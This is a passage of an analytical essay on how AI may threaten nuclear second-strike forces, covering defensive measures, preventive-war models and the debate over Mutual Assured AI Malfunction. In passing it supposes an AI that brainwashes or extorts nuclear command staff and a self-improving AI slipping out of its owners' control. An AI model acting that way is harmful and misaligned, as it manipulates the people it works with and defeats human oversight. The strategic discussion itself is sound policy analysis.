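Dispersal gives B more places to hit, and movement forces B's AI to track every weapon until the moment of attack. A could begin by keeping more of its submarines at sea and more bombers away from their home bases, which would require extra crews, fuel and maintenance. In 1956 RAND estimated that even a very large attack on runways would leave at least half of the best airfields usable. Storing enough jet fuel at the spare fields for one strike would cost about $80 million, even if they had none to start with. New submarines cost far more. If B filled the oceans with cheap sensors, A might need to keep its submarines elsewhere. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race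 and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

Decoys give the same kind of AI false targets. A dummy launcher costs much less than a missile, and B must either identify it as a dummy or waste weapons on it. A could also move its forces at random. Fearon points out that if a general chooses a route by flipping a coin in private, no AI can anticipate the choice before the order goes out. A could pick patrol areas this way almost immediately and at almost no cost, although maintenance schedules and crews' habits might still leave patterns for B's AI to find.

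Hardening makes B use more weapons, or more accurate ones, on each target, so it helps if AI has made B's attacking weapons cheap and plentiful. It does not hide the targets. The shelters that RAND recommended in 1956 relied on early missiles being inaccurate, and they would have lost much of their value as missiles improved. A new silo could lose its value in the same way, and A could not move it. A should therefore be wary of relying on hardening alone against an AI whose abilities it cannot foresee.

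Command systems need a different kind of protection, because B might attack them through software. Fearon recommends much more rigorous "air-gapping", which means cutting a system off from outside networks. Some orders still have to travel by radio, and he suggests protecting those with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. If the sender uses each code only once and keeps the tables secret, no amount of computing power can recover the message. Fearon admits, however, that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the staff who run the system.

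Redundancy helps protect command systems against physical attacks. RAND's analysts found that even small attacks on key cities would disrupt SAC's telephone communications. They recommended mobile headquarters, sheltered control rooms at bases and relay vans kept away from likely targets. These backups do not have to work instantly, as long as A's command system recovers before B can destroy the remaining weapons. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that an attack on the leadership and its communications would probably suppress decisions for only minutes or hours.

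A also needs a way to act on unclear warnings without starting a war. RAND proposed a series of graded responses, in which SAC would react to false alarms fairly often but only with steps it could reverse. Bombers could take off and fly to a set point, then return to base unless they received an order to continue. RAND estimated that a faster response would cost about $350 million over six years and that better warning would cost about $850 million. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so A has a reason to keep some bombers even if its missiles are harder to destroy.

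### Measures that can also help an attacker

Extra warheads mainly help A against missile defence, which they can overwhelm. They help much less if they sit on launchers that B can destroy on the ground. If AI made B's interceptors ten times cheaper than A's missiles, as in Pimpale's example, A would also lose a race on cost and would have to cut its own costs or find a way around the defence. If the new warheads were accurate enough to hit silos, A could use them in a disarming strike of its own.

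Varying the means of delivery can help A get its weapons past B's defence. American missile defence, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon also mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, so the defender cannot work out where to intercept them. Each new type of weapon gives B another problem to solve, but it takes years to develop and gives A another way to attack. Fearon even raises the possibility of hiding weapons in B's territory in advance, but if B discovered one, its leaders could easily take it for the start of an attack.

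Missile defence is expensive when it has to cover a whole country. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be reasonably sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch. The defender does not know where the launch will happen, so it has to spread its interceptors in orbit around the planet. The Trump administration estimated that its planned national shield, Golden Dome, would take three years to build, and even that is optimistic, according to the essay.

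If A only wants to preserve its ability to retaliate, it can place a smaller defence around its silos and bomber bases, because only some of them have to survive. What A chooses to defend also determines how much the defence helps it to attack. A mediocre shield over A's cities could stop the few missiles that B had left after a first strike by A. A shield over A's silos would help A little in such an attack, because B would probably aim its surviving missiles at other targets.

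AI can support all of these measures. A could have its own AI look for a plan to destroy A's forces, as it fears B's AI is doing. This would avoid the mistake of the war games, since the AI would be free to go around A's defences. It could also look for flaws in A's networks before B found them. But a method for finding A's submarines might also work on B's, and a list of A's weaknesses would be very valuable to B if it leaked.

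Using AI also introduces new faults into the systems A wants to protect. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams warned that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. She wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct independent reviews of the danger of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. She doubts that reviewers can still assume either that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. A would therefore be safer using AI to find weaknesses during exercises, when people have time to check the results, than relying on it to interpret warnings in a crisis.

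### The AGI Rideout strategy

A also has to protect its ability to invent new defences, and much of that ability may come from its AI industry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way for the United States to do this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and is meant to let the United States get through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster.

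They think countries are moving towards an all-out race because of a belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They see such a race as a serious danger to the United States in itself. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online critique of the strategy, lists the assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller see behind a policy of racing. The United States must reach AGI first, the benefits must come quickly and last, rivals must not attack in the meantime, and American society must be able to cope with the disruption. Each assumption may be plausible, but the policy needs all of them. Five independent assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, would all hold only about a third of the time.

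The first half of the strategy would make the AI industry more resilient. According to the critique, this includes hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key people. An attack would then achieve less, so a worried rival would have less reason to try one. Mueller's earlier chapter in Kreps and colleagues described three ways to avert such attacks: making them likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation are weaker here because a rival might use sabotage that nobody could trace, but spare capacity would still help in that case.

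The second half would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they change. The critique describes two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office coordinating the effort. The intelligence centre would try to identify dangerous military uses of AI early enough for the United States to prepare a response.

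Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be safe even if a rival gets ahead in AI, so their strategy does not aim to win the race. It does not aim to restrict AI either, because they want to avoid disrupting American technical progress and to leave the country's leaders as many options as possible however AI develops. According to the critique, they also reject large attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure because such attacks could set off the catastrophe that the strategy is meant to prevent. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, makes a similar case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides could retaliate, and that a standing threat to attack first, as in MAIM, reverses that logic.

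*Analytical Evaluation Report* praises the account of the problem but doubts the proposed solution. It questions the claim that Rideout would be "relatively low-cost", because dispersal and spare capacity would take money, computing power and engineers away from AI development. This objection is fair, since RAND's 5 per cent was an estimate for bombers in 1956 and there is no reason to expect the same figure for data centres. The critique's second objection is that it is contradictory to doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while expecting an intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications. That objection is weaker, at least for threats that need new hardware, because a network of underwater sensors would leave much more evidence than an improvement in a model's reasoning.

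### Whether A could adapt in time

Most of these measures take time, and AI may leave A with less time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. The essay predicts that AI will open similar gaps by automating military research, putting one country years or even decades ahead. A state without comparable AI might keep building defences against weapons that its rival had already replaced.

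A is safe as long as it can notice a new threat, design an answer and deploy it before B's plan is ready. AI could shorten B's design work enormously, but B would still have to make the equipment and train people to operate it. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for drone swarms, which would require factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before it became a military force. Only a plan that worked mainly through software could skip these steps. A should therefore isolate and back up its command system before it sees any evidence of a threat, but it can wait for some evidence before paying for a new class of submarine.

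By the essay's own account, B probably could not destroy all of A's hidden weapons at once. Camouflage and decoys are cheap, and an attacker might have to fire warheads across large stretches of ocean to be confident of sinking submarines. Hiding weapons may also stay cheaper than finding them. Suppose A has 50 mobile launchers and B plans to fire two warheads at each, or 100 in all. If A adds 450 decoys that B cannot tell from the real launchers, B needs 1,000 warheads. China has only about 600, according to the essay.

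If better AI let B recognise 90 per cent of the decoys, only 45 would still fool it, and B would need 190 warheads. A would have to build ten decoys for each one that fooled B. Hiding would still be cheaper if ten decoys cost less than the two warheads they absorbed, but not if B could identify nearly all of them. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic military contests that AI could reshape. Fearon expects the hiders to keep their advantage, partly because sorting so much sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

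A state can build decoys without advanced AI, but it may need good AI to learn which details reveal them as decoys. The essay's forecasts therefore differ by country. According to the essay, the United States would probably fail to escape China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use each period of American doubt to strengthen its forces further. The forecasts are more pessimistic for Russia, which the essay describes as almost unable to compete in AI, and for the smaller nuclear powers, which have fewer warheads and less varied forces.

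A's surviving weapons must also threaten something that B's leaders value, and building more submarines does not ensure that they do. One reader of the essay objected that an AI in charge of a country might accept almost total destruction to win, because the country could disperse its AI infrastructure and restore lost systems from copies. The author replied that a democratic United States would not attack China unless almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, but agreed that leaders who no longer needed their population for industry might take greater risks with it.

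They also would not stop A from falling behind economically. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces will become obsolete, leaving it vulnerable to a political collapse like the Soviet Union's. Fearon points instead to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since a country can be impossible to conquer and still decline. To avoid both conquest and decline, Russia would need a protected arsenal and access to advanced AI, which the essay suggests China might supply.

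## The case for striking first

A's arsenal deters B only while enough of it could survive an attack. Suppose A's leaders expect B's AI to be able to see through their decoys and find their submarines within a few years. For now, A could attack B's data centres and B would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons, because A could still retaliate. Once B could disarm A, it would no longer have that reason to hesitate. The case for striking first is that A should attack before then.

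Anyone making this case has to explain why A would not do better to bargain. War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. B could, for example, promise to leave A alone.

### Why B's promise would not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely share. In 1904 Japan's leaders had a better army than Russia believed, but they could not prove it without revealing how they planned to win. B would have similar trouble showing A what its AI can and cannot do.

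The other reason is the commitment problem, which arises even when neither side hides anything. Suppose B promises that if A holds back now, B will never use its future strength to take A's territory or dictate its policies. A would accept that deal if it could rely on B's promise. But once B can disarm A, B can get more by breaking the promise, and no court or police force can make B keep it. A's leaders can foresee this. B could offer concessions now, while A is still strong, but even if B gave up everything in dispute this year, A might lose more than that in later years.

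In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other perfectly and both want to avoid the costs of war, but the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. So A's leaders would have a reason to strike if they expected demands over trade, allies or disputed territory that they could no longer refuse, even if they did not believe B was planning a nuclear attack.

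Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large a shift in power makes it better for a weakening state to fight now than to wait. If war destroys a share w of everything the two states are competing for, and both care about the long run, the threshold is a fall of w/(1 − w) in the weakening state's chance of winning. If war destroyed a tenth of what was at stake, an expected fall of about 11 percentage points would be enough. If it destroyed half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. By this reasoning, a short conventional war might be worth fighting to prevent a decline, but a nuclear exchange would not.

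Powell assumes, however, that a later war would be just as destructive as one now, which limits what the stronger state can demand. If B could one day disarm A without retaliation, it could demand everything. A would then prefer even a small chance of winning a terrible war now. But Powell's model treats losing everything as the worst outcome, and as equally bad whether it happens through war or surrender. Most of A's people would probably survive submission to B, while a nuclear war would kill many of them.

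A has a commitment problem too. As Fearon notes, if the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no need to attack now. A could make that commitment with a dead hand, but this would work only if B's AI could not disable it along with the rest of the arsenal.

States keep many of their promises today because they expect to deal with one another again and can punish cheating. According to the online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a state that got far enough ahead in AI could escape punishment, so a state that was behind might see no better option than to go to war before that happened. Its leaders would be acting on a forecast, so the incentive could arise before the technology existed.

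### Why the first attack might be limited

If A did attack, it would probably not begin with a nuclear strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers an American project to build superintelligence. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would reasonably see the project as a threat to their existence. Provoking a full American nuclear retaliation would be just as bad for them. But they might judge that they could destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead, and that the war would stay limited because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

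Katzke and Futerman think such an attack could involve cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for battlefield use. They add that having a non-nuclear option may make an attack more likely, because the attacker expects a milder response. That expectation could be wrong, since B may see a missile strike on its data centres as a much more serious escalation than A does.

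They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players risked nothing, but it does show that people who think through the losing side's position can persuade themselves to attack.

Katzke and Futerman do not recommend one. They use the danger as an argument against an American race for superintelligence, because a rival that expected superintelligence to be militarily decisive would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

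- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have nobody to race against.
- It might keep the project secret. But a project of that size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. But then the race would be very close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

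Secrecy can also make research more vulnerable to attack. If rivals can steal the research, the American project will help them keep up. But if the United States prevents theft by moving everything to a few guarded sites, one attack can do much more damage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer a world in which nobody races, and would race only if it expected the other to. The danger of concentrating research also means that a limited attack looks most attractive to A while B's programme depends on a few sites that A can see.

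### Putting rough numbers on the choice

A's leaders have to compare a risk they would take now with a risk they might face later. Let p be the chance that a strike succeeds, D the cost if it fails and C the cost if it succeeds. C includes the people killed, the diplomatic damage and any limited retaliation. The expected cost of striking is

(1 − p)D + pC

If A waits, there is a chance q that B will later disarm it, and A then suffers a loss L. Waiting therefore costs qL, and striking looks better when

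q > [(1 − p)D + pC] / L

A could also prepare by dispersing its forces or protecting its command system, at a cost of K. If preparing lowers the chance of being disarmed to q′, A's total expected cost is K + q′L.

All the numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works. D and L are both 100, C is 10 and K is 2. Without preparation, q is 0.4.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
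| Weak strike (p = 0.3) | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 | 73 |
| Strong strike (p = 0.9) | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |
| Wait | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Prepare, and it works (q′ = 0.1) | 2 + 0.1 × 100 | 12 |
| Prepare, and it fails (q′ = 0.4) | 2 + 0.4 × 100 | 42 |

The weak strike makes sense only if q is above 0.73, while the strong one makes sense if q is above 0.19. Two governments that fear B equally could therefore reach opposite decisions because one has better missiles or better intelligence. Preparation is better than either strike if it works. If it has no effect, it is still better than the weak strike but much worse than the strong one.

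A should at least try preparation, since it reduces A's expected loss if it lowers q by more than 0.02, but a strike may become less likely to succeed in the meantime. Suppose A spends three years building decoys and then learns that B's AI can recognise them. If B has meanwhile buried its data centres and improved its air defences, A's chance of a successful strike may have fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, which would raise the expected loss from striking from 19 to 73. An advocate of striking first would say that A cannot keep both options open, but A may be able to if it can test its decoys early, while a strike is still likely to succeed.

 

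The example also favours striking by treating a failed strike and a later disarmament as equally bad. A failed strike could bring nuclear retaliation, whereas a disarmed A might only have to obey B. If L is 50 instead of 100, the strong strike needs q above 0.38. The weak strike would need q above 1.46, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. A limited attack strengthens the case for striking. With L back at 100, if failure means a loss of only 30 because B responds in kind, even a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of 20 and looks better than waiting once q passes 0.2. This is why the limited attack that Katzke and Futerman describe is so tempting, and why a mistake about B's response would be so dangerous.

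A may also have to keep paying for its preparations. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to an expensive peace even if it could deter its rival indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union for ever would drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". If A had to pay 2 every year, successful preparation would have cost more than the strong strike by the fifth year.

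### When each side fears the other will go first

B has been passive so far, but its leaders can make the same calculations, and they may fear A as much as A fears them. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could reinforce each other until two states fought a war that neither wanted. In the version in his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

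Suppose a state's losses would be *a* if it struck first and *b* if its rival did. A state that wants to minimise its losses will strike when it thinks the chance of its rival striking is above *a*/*b*. Let *b* be 100. If both sides have secure forces, striking first hardly helps, because the victim will retaliate anyway, so *a* might be 95. The state would then strike only if it were more than 95 per cent sure that its rival was about to. If AI made both arsenals vulnerable, striking first might prevent most of the retaliation, and *a* might fall to 20. The state would then strike if it thought the chance of an attack was just over 20 per cent, even though neither government had become more hostile.

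Schelling's own model also allows for a simultaneous attack. He sets the value of peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at h, being surprised at −h and a simultaneous attack at 0. Both sides hold back as long as each puts the chance of an unprovoked attack by the other below 1 − h. If h is 0.5 and each side puts that chance at 20 per cent, neither attacks deliberately. If one side's estimate rises to 80 per cent, it attacks out of fear, and the other side, which had little to fear at first, attacks because it knows its rival will.

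Schelling found no gradual spiral of fear between rational leaders who know these chances. Below the threshold, fearing the other side's fear doesn't make either side more likely to attack, and above it, both attack at once. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, went further and identified conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first is an advantage.

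False alarms can bring the spiral back. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so that its warning system misses fewer real attacks. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half of the other's chance. Both end up at 4 per cent. If each instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both end up at 20 per cent, which is just high enough for a state with a = 20 to consider attacking on purpose, but far too low for a state with a = 95.

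This gives A a reason to make its own surprise attacks harder. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

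The pure form of this problem seems historically rare. Fearon points out that even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not worry about that advantage until late in the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. A and B would already have such a dispute, over B's AI.

### Whether the scale of nuclear war still restrains anyone

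The usual reply to all of this is that nuclear war is so terrible that nobody would risk it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, expresses that restraint as a threshold for a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is how much victory must be worth before a strike makes sense. I is the cost of mounting the strike, D is the damage from nuclear war, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. Victory must then be worth 910 if π is 0.1, but only about 12 if π is 0.9. A larger D always raises the threshold, so the prospect of nuclear war does discourage a strike, but an AI that made disarming strikes reliable would remove most of that deterrent.

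Tan thinks a race to build AGI lacks this restraint. In his model, going first means deploying one's own AGI before the rival does, and π is the chance that it turns out to be safe. If it is unsafe, a state that held back suffers as much as the one that went ahead, so the risk of catastrophe gives neither a reason to hold back. D therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the winner takes everything, the threshold is I/π.

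| Chance of success (π) | Threshold for a nuclear first strike | Threshold for deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.1 |

With π at 0.1, a state would deploy any AGI worth more than 10, but it could expect to gain only if the AGI were worth more than 910. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a shorter account for the Lowy Institute, Tan argues that a company would not build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state might if the prize were the world.

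Tan does not model an attack on the rival's AI, but his formula for a nuclear strike can show what changes when A fears B's AI. He treats waiting as safe because a credible second strike preserves the status quo, but A's leaders doubt that. If they expect to lose qL by waiting, the numerator becomes I + (1 − π)D − qL. With q at 0.5 and L at 100, the threshold falls from 910 to 410 when π is 0.1. It falls below zero when π is 0.9, so A would strike even if it gained nothing from victory except safety.

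Tan also assumes that the loser of the AI race cannot retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every field. He does not establish this strong assumption. B would still need time to build whatever its AGI designed, and in the meantime A would have its whole arsenal. Katzke and Futerman are more careful. They hold that superintelligence must defeat nuclear deterrence before it gives anyone a decisive advantage.

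If A can retaliate, B again has some reason to hold back. Suppose B expects A to inflict a loss of 100 on it if B's AGI works. B suffers that loss for going first, so it does not cancel out, and B's threshold rises to 110 when π is 0.1 and to about 101 when π is 0.9. But A would have to make B believe the threat, and a country's threat to risk destruction is less believable over a rival's new software than over a nuclear attack. Leaving the loser with some of the benefits does less to restrain B. If A kept a quarter of them, Tan's thresholds would only double, to 20 and 2.2, and the size of the catastrophe would still make no difference.

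### What the models leave out

A's leaders would not know any of these numbers, and some errors in estimating them would do much more harm than others. Suppose q is 0.25 and A's generals believe p is 0.9. They calculate an expected loss of 19 from striking and 25 from waiting, so they recommend a strike to reduce the expected loss by 6. If p is actually 0.3, the expected loss from striking is 73, which is 48 more than from waiting. p and q are also probably linked. An AI good enough to threaten A's submarines might also help B detect and survive an attack, so p may be lowest when q is highest.

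Most of these models also have only two players. Suppose A faces two rivals, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of becoming able to disarm it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 44 per cent, so the expected loss from waiting is 44. The expected loss from a strong strike on one rival would be 19 if the strike removed the whole danger, but it is about 42 because the other rival remains. A would have started a war for almost no gain, and the second rival might benefit from the damage to A and the first rival. Better-protected submarines would help against both rivals.

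The model also defines a successful strike as one that ends the danger, but B could rebuild its data centres. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object more generally in *The Armed Peace* that the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack, but not how fighting would solve the problem. If success only halved the chance of A being disarmed later, a strong strike would look better than waiting only when q was above about 0.35, instead of 0.19. Even that assumption favours the attacker, because B would probably rebuild in places that were harder to hit, and its leaders would have a much stronger reason to want A disarmed.

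## Two alternatives: limited sabotage and mutual restraint

Some writers think A has alternatives to attacking B's data centres or trusting its own defences. One group proposes that A threaten to sabotage B's AI projects, starting with measures far short of war. Another proposes that A promise to leave B's AI alone in exchange for B's promise never to use it to destroy or dominate A.

### Sabotage as a threat

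In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers already live under the first arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, so any government that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect a rival to wreck its project before it succeeds. The arrangement needs no treaty, as long as governments recognise how exposed their projects are.

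A project becomes a target when it could bring its owner lasting dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The result might be superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. B could use it to disarm A, or could lose control of it, which might endanger everybody. A would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if it trusted B's leaders.

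MAIM has its own escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which might make B's model perform worse than expected without B knowing why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then missile strikes on the same targets. The top step is broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to improve their cyberattacks so that they can stay on the lower steps. Kahn's ladder also places secret sabotage on its lower steps.

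All of this is preventive attack, because A would act well before B was ready to strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it "AI preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike in the usual case for striking first, A starts with the least escalatory action it can and tells B in advance what would provoke an attack, so A never has to attack if the threat works.

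Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such a stand-off to look after itself. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding that nobody builds a project too well protected to sabotage. They doubt that such protection would work anyway. Burying a very large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. They also want governments to:

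- tell each other which steps they would take, and in what order
- build large data centres far from cities
- keep advanced chips away from extremists and rogue regimes
- accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building forbidden models, which would protect its other secrets.

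An agreement not to protect AI projects too well clashes with Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy. If B hardened and dispersed its AI industry, a government that believed in MAIM could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance, even if B was only afraid of A's missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions.

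### Where the red line would be

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that states will respond while a rival is building superintelligence, but he doubts that MAIM would deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists his seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both must understand where it is. Two concern the threat, which the deterring state must have the means and the will to carry out. The last two concern the rival, which must expect to lose more than it gains and must be a government that responds to such calculations.

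He thinks MAIM's red line fails all three of its tests. A recursion might move too fast to detect and stop. B could also approach it in small steps, each too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate AI research, would not help much, because models tend to improve at many things at once, so a better programming assistant is also a better AI researcher. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training. He also thinks the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade B to accept inspections, but without inspections A cannot tell when to carry out the threat. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues that governments would find it harder to follow each other's progress than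 MAIM assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a clear enough line and that, according to most projections, it would take months or years to reach superintelligence. If acting then proved too late, inspections would let governments agree on earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to work.

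The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because both sides know when an attack has taken down a power grid, whereas AI could take over AI research gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. There might be no particular week in which B crossed the line. MAIM's trigger also doesn't cover everything A fears, because B might look for a way to disarm A with a model it already has.

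### Whether sabotage would stop anything

MAIM relies more on denial, which means making a project likely to fail, than on punishment. Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than cause delays. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many different machines under different owners before anyone switched them off. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

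The critics at RAND reach a similar conclusion about missiles. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) find the basic threat unconvincing. Mazarr later restated the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The critics also ask why B would give in, since it would lose its project whether it stopped the work itself or A sabotaged it.

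As an invented example, suppose B values success at 100 and the project costs 10. If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project for good, B would still expect to gain 40 by going ahead. Sabotage alone would deter B only if it had more than a 90 per cent chance of working. At 50 per cent, A would also have to threaten B with a further loss of more than 80 if the project failed, because B might be beyond punishment if it succeeded. A loss that large would probably mean attacking things other than AI, which is at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

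Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if B never stops. B would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If B continued anyway, other states would know what kind of state they faced and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

A delay is a poor result for Abecassis, who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, but it is more useful to A, which wants to keep its second strike. Two more years might be enough for A to disperse its launchers or isolate its command system. If A did not use the time well, however, it would still have to decide whether to attack in earnest, and by then B would know that A was willing to.

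In a 2025 essay, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable advantage. Like Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney wondered whether governments would see the danger early enough to act aggressively. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare to spy on and disrupt their rivals' technology, and need little excuse to include AI.

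Their remaining objection is that nuclear retaliation is more reliable than sabotage and easier to trace to its source. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. B has a reason not to start its project if it expects anyone to ruin it. This argument is sound for denial, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that early sabotage would show B it had crossed a line. B's engineers would learn nothing from sabotage that they mistook for a software fault. If they did detect it, they might blame A for something a third country had done.

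### Whether it would stay limited

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Rehman and his colleagues expected each side to watch the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing when it had become dangerous. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". B would also have a reason to hurry, because it could probably prevent A's attack if it reached superintelligence first.

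Hendrycks and Khoja agree that most of this would happen in any race to superintelligence. Even without MAIM, they argue, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack, and agreed steps and inspections would at least give them something to try before war. They suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say that this describes the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage would be self-defence.

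The argument for MAIM is strongest if governments already intend to attack, because MAIM would then only bring some order to what they would do anyway. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way so far. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage would expose both countries to a new danger. Even covert sabotage could look like the start of a nuclear war if the target shared computers with B's early-warning network.

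### What each side would promise

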